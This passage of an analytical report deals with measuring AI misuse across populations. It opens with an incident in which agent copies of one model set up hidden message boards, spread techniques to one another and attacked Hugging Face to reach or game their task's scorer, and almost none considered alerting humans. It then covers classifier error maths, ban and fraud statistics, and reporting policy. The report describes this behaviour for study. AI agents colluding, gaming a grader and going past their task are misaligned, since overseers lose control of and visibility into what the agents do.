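When hundreds of agents do the same thing, they may have influenced one another, or they may be near-identical systems responding the same way to the same situation. Plenty of evidence from the incident supports the second explanation. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. They had the same kind of task, and ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way.

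The habit of setting up message boards probably came from such common causes. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face*, traces the breach back to an internal test on 7 May. On 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security alert led staff to agents using an improvised board, but the staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it erased the messages on 6 July. By 8 July, newly launched agents had set up two more boards, and the agent that started the larger one did not know about the other. The new agents had no old messages to copy, but they may have learned the habit in training, where agents had also used such boards.

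The evidence for transmission is better for particular techniques. Personal mailboxes on the board show both independent invention and copying. One agent created a mailbox on 9 July, and another apparently had the same idea independently about five hours later. The next day, a third agent looked at a mailbox that followed the second agent's naming pattern and then made its own, referring in its reasoning to "this new convention".

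The attack itself seems to have had both kinds of cause. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it. That motive came largely from their shared situation, but most probably learned from the board that Hugging Face was a place to look. Only 25 cited an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. The categories overlap, and Wijk and colleagues did not check them in detail. One agent gave both kinds of reason for continuing the attack: "task impossible, peers doing it."

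The jump from 20% to over 90% is good evidence that news of the breakthrough changed what agents did. It doesn't show that the behaviour passed along a chain of agents, because hundreds of them could have read the same post. If they did, deleting that post early would have prevented much of the spread, but in a chain, each new participant would have been another source.

Wijk and colleagues also had an AI model score messages from 1 to 5 by how much each one changed what its reader did. These scores come closer to measuring transmission than a count of messages does, but the model had to guess what the reader would have done without the message. The most important gap in the data is that nearly all the transcripts come from agents that had used the board. The transcripts therefore can't show how many of the other agents, which ran the same model on similar tasks, would have attacked Hugging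 Face on their own.

### How to tell them apart

Mistaking a common cause for transmission makes the estimated reproduction number too high. Suppose 10% of agents adopt a behaviour after a contact, but 6% would have adopted it anyway. The contact then adds about four percentage points, and the reproduction number in the earlier example falls from 2 to 0.8. Transmission alone can't sustain the behaviour at that level, but it persists because agents keep starting it independently. While most agents are still unaffected, each agent that starts independently leads to a total of about five affected agents, including itself.

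An experiment could test whether agents pick up an attack from one another or each arrive at it independently. Researchers would run many groups of agents with the same model, tasks and simulated target, and give a working message board to half of the groups, chosen at random. If the attack rate were the same with and without a board, transmission would not be needed to explain the attacks. The number of groups matters more than the number of agents, because 500 agents on one board influence one another and so provide only one observation of how far a behaviour spreads. A third set of groups could have boards without any messages about the attack, to test whether the messages' content matters or only the presence of other agents.

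Researchers could also plant a harmless but arbitrary detail, such as an odd file name, in one agent's instructions. Identical models might all choose to attack the same company, but they are unlikely to generate the same odd name independently. If the name turned up in other agents' work, researchers could trace which agents had copied which. The false belief about the scorer is a less reliable marker, because agents could also get it from the published paper on ExploitGym.

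The existing records allow a rougher test. Some agents started at the same time but found the board hours apart. If they tended to join the attack soon after reading about it, however long they had been running, that would suggest transmission. The reconstructed timestamps are probably accurate enough, since their median error was 12 seconds in the main check, although a few were wrong by hours. But agents that found the board early may already have been more inclined to break rules, so this comparison would be less reliable than an experiment.

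### An evolutionary reading

If agents do pass behaviour on, the versions that are best at spreading may become more common. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, names three conditions for applying evolutionary game theory to a population of agents:

- The agents interact productively, and their decisions affect other agents and humans.
- Their "genetic code", such as a file of instructions, changes at random or in response to circumstances.
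- Success allows an agent to spread its changed code, in whole or in part.

Chassang studies these conditions in a game in which AI agents run farms. The agents trade hops and barley to make beer, then decide how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Each farm follows a "constitution", a short list of principles that a language model revises every round. A farm that invests more is more likely to win new farms, which inherit its constitution, so generosity towards humans is a disadvantage.

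The table shows the results for four starting constitutions, averaged over ten runs of 100 rounds with 100 farms. Under all four, farms should give humans at least half of their beer, although the last allows 30% when a trading partner does not commit to sharing.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to humans | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|
| Share with humans | 13.9% | 99% |
| Also refuse to trade with farms that don't share | 21.6% | 92% |
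| Also refuse farms that aren't selective about partners | 26.7% | 76% |
| Same, but relax the rules when sharing is low | 33.0% | 77% |

Refusing to trade with selfish farms slowed the decline but did not stop it. Under the first three constitutions, the share going to humans averaged only about 6% in the last 20 rounds. Chassang's equations help explain why. If strict farms give away half their output and trade only with one another, they lose ground once selfish farms exceed a third of the population. The fourth constitution did better because its farms gave up less when they were outnumbered.

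Chassang calls the model a "stylized abstraction meant to describe a speculative far away future", but argues that the Hugging Face incident already shows similar dynamics. The agents cooperated, and their goals shifted as they read the board, which he sees as direct counterparts to the first two conditions. The third fits only partly, because the reports contain no sign that agents made full copies of themselves. He thinks the agents instead spread memes, Richard Dawkins's term for ideas that replicate and compete as genes do.

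The meme version fits the incident better than the farming game does. Some agents ran experiments that risked ruining their own tasks to get information for the others. Selection among whole agents would work against such sacrifices, but the information can spread even if the agent that found it fails. The falsification methods also suggest selection among ideas, since the method that came with ready-made code spread and the earlier ones did not. But this is one comparison from a few days of activity, and it can't show that ideas evolved over many rounds of copying, so the evidence for transmission is stronger than the evidence for evolution.

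Chassang also suggests training agents to recognise harmful behaviour in other agents and report it. Reports could lower the reproduction number by letting people shut down affected agents sooner. Agents do not seem to report harmful behaviour reliably without such training. An AI search of the Hugging Face transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

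## Measuring misuse after release

Records of real use can show whether a forecast of misuse was right. Developers hold the most detailed records, because every request to a hosted model passes through their servers. But they publish little of this data, and they can't see what offenders do with other companies' models. Police records cover harm from any model, but victims often can't tell whether the offender used AI.

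| Record | What it counts | What it misses | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers run on traffic | Requests that software flags as misuse | Misuse that looks innocent | The developer |
| Banned accounts | Accounts closed for any breach of the rules | Offenders who escape notice, and how many people are behind the accounts | The developer |
| Threat reports | Cases that investigators studied and chose to publish | Everything else they saw or overlooked | The developer |
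| Incident databases | Events that became public, mostly through the press | Private, minor or unreported harm | The database's editors |
| Police and fraud statistics | Complaints and reported losses | Victims who don't report, or don't notice the AI | Police and governments |

### From flagged requests to real misuse

A classifier is a program, often a second AI model, that sorts requests into misuse and ordinary use. Two numbers describe how accurate it is:

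- Sensitivity is the share of real misuse that the classifier flags.
- Specificity is the share of innocent requests that it leaves unflagged.

The flagged rate is a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence, the share of requests that are in fact misuse, gives:

prevalence = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

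Suppose a classifier with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9% flags 0.12% of requests. The prevalence of misuse is then (0.0012 − 0.001)/(0.8 − 0.001), or about 0.025%, roughly a fifth of the flagged rate. In a million requests, about 250 are misuse. The classifier catches 200 of these and misses 50, and it also flags about 1,000 innocent requests.

The next table keeps the flagged rate and sensitivity the same and changes only the specificity.

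| Specificity | Prevalence |
|---|---|
| 99.99% | 0.138% |
| 99.95% | 0.088% |
| 99.9% | 0.025% |
| 99.88% | 0% |

If the specificity is 0.02 percentage points lower than the developer thinks, there is no misuse, and if it is 0.05 points higher, there is more than three times as much as the developer estimated. Sensitivity matters far less here, since halving it to 40% only doubles the prevalence.

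Few developers could measure specificity this precisely. If reviewers collect 10,000 innocent requests and the classifier wrongly flags ten of them, the estimated specificity is 99.9%, but the 95% interval runs from about 99.82% to 99.95%. The prevalence could then be anything from zero to 0.09%.

Checking the flags themselves takes less work. Suppose reviewers read 600 randomly chosen flagged requests and find that 100 are real misuse. One-sixth of the flagged rate is 0.02%, and dividing this by the sensitivity of 80% gives 0.025% again. This calculation doesn't need the specificity, and if the sensitivity is right, the 95% interval is only about 0.021% to 0.029%.

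Sensitivity is harder to check, because reviewers have to find misuse that the classifier missed. In the example, only one unflagged request in 20,000 is misuse. Reviewers can oversample requests that the classifier nearly flagged and correct for this afterwards, but they would still rarely find misuse that the classifier scored as harmless. Testing the classifier on known examples of misuse is easier but probably overestimates its sensitivity, since those examples leave out misuse that nobody has caught.

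False alarms can also make a forecast look more accurate than it was. OpenAI checked its forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the same automated graders that produced them, which is a fair test of whether the simulation predicts the graders' output. But if a developer forecasts a flagged rate of 0.12% and later measures 0.14%, the error rates above imply that the forecast for real misuse was 0.025% and the actual rate was 0.05%. Real misuse is then twice the forecast, even though the flagged rate is only slightly higher.

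### Banned accounts

Anthropic has published a count of banned accounts for each half-year since July 2024. The first figure in the table comes from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), and the others from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and the January 2026 and July 2026 editions of the same page. The appeals data for late 2025 are as quoted by No AI Lockout, a campaign site.

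| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals |
|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 |

Anthropic's bans rose nearly eightfold in the first half of 2026, but misuse may not have risen. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of users or a breakdown of the reasons for bans alongside these counts, so the rise could come from more customers, better detection or a wave of automated sign-ups. Some bans are also unrelated to harm. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists signing up from an unsupported location as one ground for a ban. The 2025 pages reporting the counts mention only breaches of the usage policy, while the 2026 pages add the terms of service and the rules on supported regions, so the later figures may also cover more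 kinds of breach.

Appeals give some evidence of how often bans are mistaken. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, or 10.6% of appeals, compared with about 3.3% in the previous half-year. If unappealed bans were wrong at the same rate, 1.2 million of the 11.4 million bans would be mistakes. The true figure is probably lower, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal.

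The company's child-safety figures are easier to interpret because it reports how it found each case. In the same six months, it sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for suspected child abuse material. Of these, 12,614 came from comparing files with a list of known abuse images. This method misses images that aren't on the list, and it detects what users upload, so it doesn't measure how often people try to produce such material with the model.

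### Threat reports

Developers' threat reports explain how offenders work, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many there are. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) covers ten cases, four of which probably originated in China. This doesn't mean that China accounts for 40% of misuse, because investigators find more cases where they look harder, and they choose which ones to publish.

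These reports are more useful as evidence of what an operation achieved. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian campaign that ran a fake research centre in Latin America and an Iranian one that placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under invented journalists' names. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, the Russian campaign probably led politicians in several countries to comment publicly. OpenAI rated the Russian campaign five on a six-point scale of impact, higher than any operation it had previously disrupted, but did not disclose how many accounts were involved.

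OpenAI also had the operators' internal reports as evidence of harm, but it couldn't confirm all their claims, and the operators had asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for. Offenders who report to a boss or a client have a reason to exaggerate, so researchers can't take their records at face value either.

Google's descriptions of misuse have become more alarming, but they don't show how many attackers use Gemini, Google's model, or what share of its traffic those attackers produce. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described productivity gains in research on targets, deception and malware development. The May edition described a shift by attackers to "industrial-scale application" of AI. Google has also reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI.

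iAfrica's *Google Warns of Rising AI Use by State-Backed Hackers in Late 2025* reports that Google blocked more than 100,000 prompts meant to copy Gemini's reasoning abilities. This is the clearest number from Google, but it doesn't show how many users were involved, because one automated campaign could have sent all the prompts. The main victim of such copying would also be Google itself, so the number doesn't measure misuse that mainly harms others.

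Microsoft reported in April 2025 that it had stopped $4 billion in attempted fraud over the previous year, but that total includes fraud that didn't involve AI. Of the four companies' figures, OpenAI's is still the closest to a rate, at 15.9 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 replies that complied with requests about violent wrongdoing.

### What one espionage case can establish

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to try to spy on about 30 organisations. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes that the Chinese state sponsored it. The company reports that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that a few of the break-ins succeeded.

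The case shows that a commercial model can do most of the work in such a campaign, and that at least one group has tried this. It also gives a rough success rate for that campaign, though a group with different targets or less skill might do much better or worse.

A single detected case in a year can't establish how common these campaigns are. If they happen independently at a steady rate and Anthropic detects every one, a single case is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate anywhere from one every 40 years to 5.6 a year. If Anthropic detects only one in ten, the range becomes one every four years to 56 a year. Nobody outside the company can check which detection rate is closer to the truth, and Anthropic may not know either. If it found three such groups the following year, the increase could reflect better detection rather than more campaigns.

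Incident databases collect many cases but have a similar problem. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor rely heavily on news coverage, so they don't depend on developers' willingness to publish. But their totals rise when journalists become more interested in AI, and entries can represent very different amounts of harm. The surge of sexualised images made with Grok involved millions of images, but an editor could reasonably record it as a single incident, like one scam call with a cloned voice. These databases are better for discovering kinds of misuse that nobody had thought to test for than for estimating how much misuse occurs.

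### Losses reported by victims

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) has the most detailed public figures on victims' losses. It covers complaints to the Internet Crime Complaint Center and is the first edition with a category for complaints that mention AI. The overall totals in the table come from PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. Business email compromise means fraud in which criminals impersonate an executive or a supplier by email.

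| | All complaints | Mention AI | All losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 1,008,597 | 22,364 (2.2%) | $20.9 billion | $893 million (4.3%) |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 (6.0%) | $8.6 billion | $632 million (7.3%) |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 (0.5%) | $3.0 billion | $30 million (1.0%) |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 (0.4%) | $216 million | $10 million (4.8%) |

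These percentages partly reflect how easily victims could notice the AI. Investment scams often use fake videos of celebrities, which a victim may later recognise as fake, but a well-written email doesn't show whether a person or an AI wrote it. The FBI accepts that many victims of investment fraud don't realise how much AI may be involved.

The formula for classifiers also applies to victims' reports. Suppose victims mention AI in 20% of the cases where offenders used it, and wrongly mention it in 1% of the others. AI would then have been involved in 6.4% of all complaints, almost three times the reported 2.2%. If victims wrongly mention it in 2% of the other cases, the figure drops to 1.2%. Nobody has measured either error rate, so the reported share could be too high or too low.

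Complaints that mention AI involve an average loss of about $39,900, nearly twice the average for other complaints. Much of the difference arises because investment fraud, which causes large losses with or without AI, makes up 19% of complaints that mention AI but only 7% of all complaints. Among investment fraud complaints, the average loss is $145,000 for those that mention AI and $117,000 for the rest. AI may make these scams more lucrative, or people who lose more may think harder about how it happened and so be more likely to mention AI.

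Trends are also hard to interpret. Phishing complaints to the FBI fell from 298,878 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025, while reported phishing losses rose from $19 million to $216 million. Better AI-written messages could produce this pattern by making each attempt more effective. But phishing complaints from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 to 48,064 in the same period. A change in how people report, or in how the FBI records complaints, seems a more likely explanation for such a large jump than a change in crime.

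The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that cases of AI-enabled fraud, blackmail and sexual abuse are well documented, but that there is limited systematic data on how common or severe they are.

### Missing logs, repeat accounts and the baseline

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no record with its developer, so investigators have to rely on evidence from the targets of misuse. According to iAfrica, a malware family called HONESTCUE used an AI company's interface to generate further malicious code, so the company could have noticed the requests. The same malware with a model built in would leave traces only on the victim's machine.

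One person can also hold many accounts. Suppose 1,000 offenders each open a new account as soon as they lose the old one. If the developer takes ten weeks to catch each account, it bans 5,200 a year. If better detection cuts that to one week, it bans 52,000, although there are still 1,000 offenders and they probably get less done. Payment details and device records can link accounts to one person, but offenders use stolen cards, and innocent people share computers.

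Adding up several companies' figures makes the double counting worse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) notes that offenders increasingly seem to use more than one company's model. A group that writes its emails with one company's model and its software with another's would appear in both totals.

Even a perfect count of crimes involving AI would not show how many of them AI caused. If 70% of the losses in the FBI's AI category would have happened without AI, then AI added only $268 million of the $893 million. AI may also add harm outside the category. A fraudster who uses AI to write scripts in half the time can call more people, and those victims have no reason to mention AI. Investigators can rarely tell what an offender would have done without AI, so estimating the added harm requires comparing groups with different access to it.

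### Designs that could separate cause from coincidence

A staggered release would allow a comparison of losses with and without a feature. Suppose a company randomly divides twenty languages into two groups of ten, and launches a voice-cloning feature in the first group in January and in the second in July. In the first half of the year, reported losses from telephone scams rise from $100,000 to $130,000 a month per million speakers in the first group, and from $100,000 to $115,000 in the second. Losses rose by $15,000 without the feature, so its estimated effect is the other $15,000 a month per million speakers. The comparison uses all telephone scams, so it does not depend on victims recognising cloned voices.

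Languages suit this design better than countries do, because a fraudster in one country can easily call a victim in another. Twenty languages is a small sample, though, and a police operation against one large gang could distort the result. If criminals can already use a competitor's product, the design measures only the marginal risk the new feature adds beyond that product, which is what the company needs to know. The design can't work for very rare events such as a biological attack, because there would almost certainly be none in either group.

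Companies could estimate how many offenders they have all missed by comparing lists. Suppose company A has identified 200 fraud groups, company B has identified 150, and 30 are on both lists. B has therefore found 15% of the groups on A's list. If it has also found 15% of all groups, there are 1,000 in total. The two companies together have identified 320 of these, so both have missed the other 680. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate fish populations.

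The estimate is too low if the same careless groups tend to end up on both lists, and too high if most groups use only one company's model. A third company's list would help detect these problems. The companies would also need a common definition of a group and a way to match identities without exposing innocent customers. Sharing a sample of labelled requests would be simpler and let each company measure its classifier's errors on the same examples.

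Outside auditors could check figures that companies now calculate for themselves. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires Anthropic to publish data on enforcement and complaints for the parts of Claude that the law covers, which it does in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). But an auditor who only reads published totals can't tell how much misuse the company missed. To estimate prevalence independently, auditors would need to draw their own random sample of traffic and label it without seeing the classifier's outputs. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident had unusual access to OpenAI's records, but they studied one event rather than sampling ordinary use.

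Auditors could also measure sensitivity directly by staging misuse. They would open accounts without telling the company's safety staff and imitate fraud campaigns against invented victims, sending no messages to real people. If the company caught 30 of 50 campaigns, its estimated sensitivity to that kind of campaign would be 60%, with a 95% interval from about 45% to 74%. Real criminals may hide better than auditors do, so auditors would need to update the tests regularly, using information from police and cases the company missed. Police could also check their own figures by having specialists examine a random sample of fraud complaints for evidence of AI use, whether or not the victim mentioned it.

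## Whether evaluation reports should include population-level estimates

AI companies already publish two kinds of document that could include an estimate of total misuse. A system card accompanies a new model and describes its tests and safeguards. A risk report covers several models and presents an argument for an overall level of risk. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

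### What two reports contain

The table compares the threat models and capability tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with those in the section on known chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026.

| | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed attackers | Biology: lone attackers, non-state groups, state programmes, insiders, autonomous agents. Cyber: well-resourced actors and smaller operations | Individuals or small groups with limited resources |
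| Number of attackers | None given | None given |
| Attempts per year | None given | No figure, but past attacks were "rare" |
| Baseline | Experts' test scores and earlier models | People with internet access but no Claude, who scored 25% |
| Harm per attack | "Multibillion-dollar consequences" in one cyber scenario | Comparison with COVID-19, which cost trillions of dollars |
| Expected harm | None given | No figure, but risk is "very low but not negligible" |
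| Uncertainty | 95% intervals on some test scores | ±13 percentage points on a trial score, plus three reasons for doubt |

Anthropic's reasoning already has the form of a population-level estimate. The company gives priority to pandemic weapons because an attack would do so much damage that the expected harm is substantial even if few people try. This is the four-factor formula without the values, and the size of the expected harm depends on those values. Anthropic cites a United Nations forecast that COVID-19 would cost the world economy nearly $8.5 trillion in lost output over two years. If an attack did the same damage, a yearly probability of 0.1% would mean expected losses of about $8.5 billion a year, and a probability of 0.001% about $85 million. Many people would call both probabilities very low, although the expected losses differ by a factor of 100.

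The uplift figures in that section all come from models older than Claude Opus 4.6. The highest, about 2.5, comes from the trial in which people used Claude Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic did not repeat the trial for Claude Opus 4.6, because it reserves these expensive trials for weaker models that might not need its stricter safeguards. This makes sense for choosing safeguards, since the strongest models get the stricter ones anyway, but it leaves Anthropic without a measured uplift for the models whose misuse could do the most harm.

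Anthropic has also given less priority to offline monitoring, which analyses conversations after they happen and could measure how often users discover jailbreaks. Anthropic did not find the results actionable enough. That may be a good reason if the aim is to block attacks, but estimating how often people attempt them requires records of this kind.

OpenAI's test scores can't be multiplied by the number of users either. The company builds its main safety test from difficult conversations and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. One of its jailbreak tests does account for persistence, because the model passes only if it withstands all of an attacker's n attempts. To estimate the number of successful attackers from the result, an analyst would still need to know how many people make that many attempts.

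The card also includes a cost estimate from Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber abilities. Assuming the same price per token, Irregular estimated that each success in its tests cost about a third as much with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol. Cheaper attacks probably mean more attacks, but nobody can calculate how many more without an estimate of the current number.

Evidence about actual offenders appears in separate publications. For example, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including fraud, cyber operations and biological misuse.

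### What the rules require

The binding rules below require developers to assess severe risks, but none requires them to publish an estimate of how many people will misuse a model.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to treating risk as a property of a population. It defines systemic risk partly by a model's reach and by whether harm can spread at scale. Annex XIII lists criteria for deciding whether a model poses systemic risk, including the number of registered users. It presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and mitigate that risk, so the number of users helps determine which developers have these duties. The Act doesn't take into account what share of the users are malicious.

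California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The act defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Harm spread over many small crimes doesn't count, so ten thousand separate frauds of $200,000 each would not meet the definition, even though they would cost $2 billion in total. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to explain publicly how they manage severe risks.

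The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and those that sign its safety chapter agree to model how each systemic risk could lead to harm and to estimate the probability and severity of that harm. They may express the estimate in numbers or in words such as "moderate", and they submit it to the EU's AI Office in a report that they don't have to publish in full.

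The U.S. AI Safety Institute makes the most detailed request, in the second draft of its misuse guidelines. It recommends that developers estimate the likelihood and impact of each combination of attacker, method and harm, using numbers as well as words if possible. The estimates should take into account attackers' motives, how many attackers may exist, and what they could do with other tools. Developers should also record how earlier predictions compared with the actual effects of similar models, which would gradually show whose estimates are reliable. The draft recommends that companies regularly publish reports on how they assess misuse, but it doesn't specifically ask them to include the likelihood estimates.

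STREAM is a voluntary 2025 standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. It asks developers to explain how a test relates to a threat, how they got the best performance out of the model, and how human experts scored. These details would make it easier to judge an estimate of p, the chance of success. But a developer can follow the standard without estimating the number of attackers.

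### Reasons to include an estimate

Companies and governments already define some of their thresholds as amounts of harm. One version of Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerned models that could significantly help people cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, according to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of one of the company's system cards. The tests use different units. Anthropic's uplift trial had a threshold of 2.8 times the control group's score, and OpenAI compares Astra's 56% on a virology test with a threshold of 31%, roughly the score of a virologist at the 80th percentile. Neither comparison shows how much harm to expect. A population-level model can connect test results to harm, as Righetti's did when it converted a rise of ten percentage points in laboratory success into expected deaths.

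Numbers would also make it easier to see what people disagree about. Outsiders can challenge an argument made in words. For example, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its rating of very low risk from automated research, which is a different risk from misuse. But the eleven reviewers of Righetti's model could also replace any of his values with their own and see how the result changed.

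One such disagreement concerns tacit knowledge, the practical skill that written instructions don't convey. OpenAI treats learning laboratory skills, including tacit knowledge, as one of the main obstacles to a biological attack. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments that rely on this obstacle may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. One explosives case is weak evidence about growing viruses, and Anthropic says experts disagree about how important tacit knowledge is. If both sides gave their estimates of the chance of laboratory success, readers could see how much the disagreement affects the risk.

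An estimate would also help companies compare safeguards by how much harm they prevent. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested how the safeguarded versions of two OpenAI models responded to biology requests:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused requests that it should refuse | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Allowed harmless requests | 99% | 95.3% |

Astra answered about half as many dangerous requests but refused nearly five times as many harmless ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many requests of each kind the model receives. Suppose a company receives 1,000 malicious and 10 million harmless biology requests a month, and the test rates apply to both. Astra's safeguards would block 167 more malicious requests and 370,000 more harmless ones, or about 2,200 harmless requests for each additional malicious one. With 100,000 malicious requests and the same number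 of harmless ones as before, the ratio would be about 22 to one.

Anthropic faced a more extreme version of this choice when it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It justified the restriction partly by citing a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. That is evidence that capable attackers exist, but to judge whether the restriction was worth what ordinary biologists lost, one would also need to know how much it slowed those programmes.

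Estimates can reassure people as well as alarm them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this eleven-month failure, from May 2025 to April 2026, as the most serious matter in Anthropic's August risk report. If each contractor had 1,000 of the 133 million chats, there were 133,000 contractors. If they were as inclined to attack as the biology PhDs in Righetti's model, there would be about a 4% chance that any of them seriously tried to build a pandemic virus in that time, and a much smaller chance that any succeeded. This estimate would be badly wrong if attackers had deliberately sought out contractor accounts, so Anthropic would need to check whether they had.

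### Objections and replies

The most common worry is that population-level estimates will look more precise than they are. The U.S. AI Safety Institute describes methods for measuring misuse risk as being at an early stage, and Anthropic finds it hard to translate test results into how much Claude would help a real attacker over several months. In Righetti's 90% interval for the yearly chance of an epidemic today, the upper end is 70 times the lower end. A journalist or a minister may repeat the middle figure and leave out the range.

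However, describing a risk as "very low" doesn't make anyone less uncertain about it. It also hides why a rating changed. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after recent incidents. A range would have shown whether Anthropic thought a catastrophe had become more likely or was only less sure that it was unlikely. The objection is stronger when the range is so wide that it would justify any decision. In that case, a developer can report a conditional estimate, such as the expected number of successes per 100 serious attempts, with and without the model. This avoids guessing the number of attackers.

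Developers also know little about people who use other companies' models. This matters even for a company that wants to report only the harm it adds. Suppose 100 criminals use AI, 50 with model A and 50 with model B. If either model disappeared, 40 of its users would switch to the other and ten would give up. Each company could truthfully report that its model adds ten criminals. But if both models disappeared and there were no others, all 100 would give up, so the two reports added together would leave out 80 of them.

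Anthropic's February report partly addresses this problem for automated research by giving separate judgements of the risk its own models add and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. Misuse reports could include numerical estimates of both. But developers would still have to guess how many attackers there are worldwide, which governments are better placed to estimate.

Companies also have an incentive to report low numbers, since a high one could bring regulation, lawsuits and bad publicity. They could do this without lying. An analyst who halved the best estimate for each of the four factors would get a total one-sixteenth as large, and might be able to defend every choice. But companies have the same incentive to understate ratings given in words, which are harder to check afterwards. If a company predicts that it will find 50 to 140 fraud groups in a year and then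 finds 600, outsiders can see that the prediction was wrong. Finding only ten would be harder to interpret, because the company might have missed the rest, so such predictions are useful only if someone independent tests the monitoring.

OpenAI raises the concern that published information could help attackers. It doesn't publish its detailed biological scenarios, and the safeguards section of the Astra card is a summary of a longer internal report. This concern is a good reason to withhold some of the factors behind a population-level estimate. If a company revealed that its monitoring caught only 40% of a certain kind of campaign, criminals would learn which kind to run. The total is much less useful to them, because knowing the expected loss from fraud doesn't show them how to commit it. A company could publish the total and show the factors to auditors or security agencies. OpenAI already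 shares its biological scenarios with selected outside experts.

Finally, estimates become outdated quickly. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, and by 29 September it had added an appendix to the card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. Such agents could raise the number of attempts per attacker even if the model's test scores stay the same. Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that document, Anthropic retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing the eleven-month gap, although the rating remained no higher than "low".

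Test scores also become less useful over time, as OpenAI showed when it retired several tests in the same card. An advantage of estimates is that their parts change at different speeds. The number of people who want to commit fraud probably changes little in six months, so a company could keep that number and update only its estimate of the model's effect. Each report should have an expiry date and list the events that would require an earlier revision, such as a new product, a failed safeguard or the release of a comparable open-weight model.

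### Who should make the estimate

The replies above suggest three arrangements. Companies could continue without estimates, each could publish its own range and the assumptions behind it, or a public body could produce one estimate for all models.

| | No estimate | Each developer's own range | One public estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Readers guess | Developers guess | Police and intelligence services have some evidence |
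| Effect of a model | Test scores only | Tests and the company's own records | Only as good as the body's access to company data |
| Criminals who switch models | Ignored | Each company sees only its own part | The body can count them once |
| Secrecy | Few new disclosures | Companies decide what to withhold | The body can use classified evidence |
| Speed | Immediate | Ready at release, if prepared in advance | Probably months |
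| Main weakness | Words hide disagreements | Companies can choose favourable values | Political pressure, and errors that affect every report |

An evaluation report can reasonably leave out population-level estimates when a test shows that the model can't perform a step that the misuse requires. Leaving them out is much harder to defend for a model such as Astra, which OpenAI places at its highest level of cyber capability, because the decision to release such a model already assumes something about how many attackers there are and how well the safeguards will stop them.

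Splitting the work between a public body and developers would work better than relying on a separate estimate from each company or a single public one. The public body would publish ranges for the number of attackers, how often they attempt attacks, and the harm they do without the model in question. Developers would estimate how their models and safeguards change those figures. Companies would then have less freedom to choose favourable values, and readers could compare reports knowing that they start from the same ranges. The U.S. AI Safety Institute already suggests that government agencies coordinate work on sensitive misuse risks in classified settings, so part of the public body's work would fit within that role.

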